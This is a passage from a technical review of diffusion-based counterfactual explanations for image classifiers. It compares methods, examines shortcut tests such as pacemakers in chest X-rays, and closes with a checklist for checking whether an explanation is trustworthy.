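| Method | Tag: flip rate | Tag: gain | Squares: flip rate | Squares: gain | Tissue: flip rate | Tissue: gain |
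|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 37.8% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 7.0% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 3.0% | 31.9% | 9.3% | 93.0% | −3.8% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 8.3% | 24.0% | −3.3% | 77.5% | 16.3% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 69.6% | 100% | 93.4% | 53.0% | 22.0% |

Flip rate is a poor guide to whether an explanation helps. In the tissue test, the most realistic of the three, DiME flipped the most labels, but its counterfactuals made the retrained classifier slightly worse. SCE flipped the fewest labels and helped the most, though it still left 78% of the errors. In the tag test, changing the target classifier from a ResNet-18 to a vision transformer cut SCE's gain from 69.6% to 30.9%.

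The squares also provide evidence for using a generator. When Bender and colleagues removed the diffusion model from SCE, its gain fell from 93.4% to 32.8%. Filtering out adversarial changes made these explanations more useful as well as more realistic, though the filter was unlikely to do harm here because the shortcut was large and visible.

These results prove that the counterfactuals contained information about the shortcut, but not that a person would notice it, because the simulated user already knew the answers. Bender and colleagues defend the simulation by arguing that human ratings can reward explanations that merely match what people expect. That is a good objection to asking people which picture they prefer, but it doesn't apply to a study that gives people counterfactuals for a classifier with a shortcut they don't know about and counts how many find it. The user study by Augustin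 and colleagues doesn't answer the question for ordinary classifiers, because it used a robust one (Section 5).

#### Removing a pacemaker to test a diagnosis

Weng and colleagues use two classifiers. The first detects the shortcut, such as a pacemaker, and its gradient guides the edit that adds or removes it. The second predicts the disease and is being tested for reliance on the shortcut. If the disease classifier's confidence changes when the pacemaker is removed, and the edit changed nothing else that matters, then the classifier was using the pacemaker. The disease classifier doesn't guide the edit, so the search for an edit can't exploit weaknesses peculiar to it.

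The suspected classifier was trained on three versions of each dataset, with the shortcut in 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive examples. The 50% version is balanced, so the shortcut carries no information about the label. The table shows the average absolute change in the classifier's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the edit added or removed the shortcut.

| Classifier predicts | Shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
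|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The order is right in every row, so the test can rank classifiers by how much they rely on a shortcut. However, the classifier in the right-hand column, for which pacemakers were no help in predicting the label, still changed its confidence by 0.12 on average, a third of the change in the fully biased one. The signed changes averaged near zero (−0.01 for removing a pacemaker and −0.02 for adding one), so increases and decreases mostly cancelled out. Side effects of the edit would produce this pattern, though the classifier may also have responded weakly to pacemakers. In either case, the 0.15 in the middle column is hard to interpret without comparing it to the 0.12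 beside it.

The test can also miss a shortcut. In the fully biased lung data, removing a chest drain lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.04 on average, while adding one raised it by 0.22. The classifier depended on the drain or something that accompanied it, because its AUROC (a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.98 to 0.65 on balanced data. The removal edits may have left traces of the drain.

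Weng and colleagues recognise that a generator could also alter signs of the disease when it removes a pacemaker. To reduce this risk, they trained the pacemaker detector only on images of diseased patients and restricted the edits with masks. The test also requires somebody to suspect the shortcut first and have labelled examples of it. It confirms or rejects that suspicion, but doesn't show that an ordinary counterfactual search would have found the pacemaker.

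#### What FiRe's pacemaker result shows

In *FiRe*, Zeng and colleagues follow the same protocol to remove pacemakers from chest X-rays at 512 by 512 pixels. They flipped 100% of the labels, with an FID of 17.4, compared with 22.0 for MaskDiME. They do not explicitly say what their classifier predicts, but under that protocol it would be the presence of a pacemaker.

FiRe can remove a pacemaker convincingly enough for a pacemaker detector to miss it, but this result doesn't show that a diagnostic classifier relied on the pacemaker. Showing that requires the second classifier that Weng and colleagues used. FastDiME and MaskDiME also had a 100% flip rate, so the flip rate doesn't distinguish them from FiRe here. Zeng and colleagues don't claim that the result generalises broadly to medical images.

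### From an edited picture to a confirmed error

Farid and colleagues provide a good model of how to follow up a counterfactual. They took ImageNet photographs that a standard classifier, ResNet-50, had got wrong, and used LDCE to edit them towards the correct label. The edits suggested three kinds of error:

- The classifier fails to recognise young bald eagles because they don't yet have white heads.
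- It takes painted wooden spoons for maracas.
- It takes closed-toe sandals for running shoes.

At this stage each was only a hypothesis. The white head could have come from what the diffusion model had learned about eagles, which LDCE uses to filter the gradient (Section 5).

When InstructPix2Pix failed to make suitable test images, the researchers searched the internet for real ones. The classifier got 88% of the young eagles wrong, 74% of the spoons and 48% of the sandals. The researchers then split the images in half, retrained the classifier's last layer on one half and tested it on the other. The error rates fell by 40%, 32% and 16%, respectively.

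Farid and colleagues report using 50 images, and the percentages are consistent with 50 for each kind of error. With 50 images, a measured rate of 48% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 61%. The reductions correspond to 10, 8 and 4 images out of 25, so they are probably percentage points. If the test halves were typical, the remaining error rates were about 48%, 42% and 32%.

The new photographs show, without using a generator, that the classifier often fails on these objects, but they are weaker evidence of why. A young bald eagle differs from an adult in the colour of its head, body and beak, and the classifier may depend on any of these. Isolating the effect of the head would require photographs of birds that differ mainly in head colour, or an edit of the head alone that flips the label on many different photographs. The retraining doesn't settle the cause either, because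 a classifier can learn to recognise young eagles without anyone knowing which feature it lacked before.

### A checklist for one explanation

The procedure of Farid and colleagues, with controls borrowed from the shortcut tests, leads to these steps:

1. Write down what the edit appears to show as a claim that could be false, such as "this classifier needs a white head to recognise a bald eagle".
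2. Repeat the explanation with a second generator, preferably one trained on different images. Pairing a pixel-space generator with a latent one is useful because they tend to lose different details. If the white head appears with both, it is less likely to be one generator's habit. If it appears with only one, either that generator added it or the other can't draw it.
3. Keep the generator and change the classifier. Use one that is known not to rely on the feature, like the balanced classifiers of Weng and colleagues. If the same feature appears just as strongly, the generator is probably supplying it.
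4. Apply the change to many other photographs and measure how the target classifier's confidence moves. Make a control edit of similar size elsewhere in the picture, and remember that a mask limits what the explanation can show (Section 6).
5. Collect new, real images with and without the feature, as similar as possible in other respects, and compare the error rates. Fifty of each is enough to detect a large difference. For medical images, a specialist should choose them without knowing the classifier's answers.
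6. If the claim holds, retrain on some of the new images and test on the rest. Also test on ordinary images, in case the repair has damaged something else.

Steps 2 and 3 take little effort with current methods, and either can expose a misleading explanation before anyone collects new data. Passing step 2 doesn't rule out a misleading explanation, because two generators trained on similar photographs may share the same bias. Step 5 is the only step that tests the claim on images no generator has made or edited, but it takes the most work, particularly in medicine, where images showing a disease without its usual treatment may be rare.
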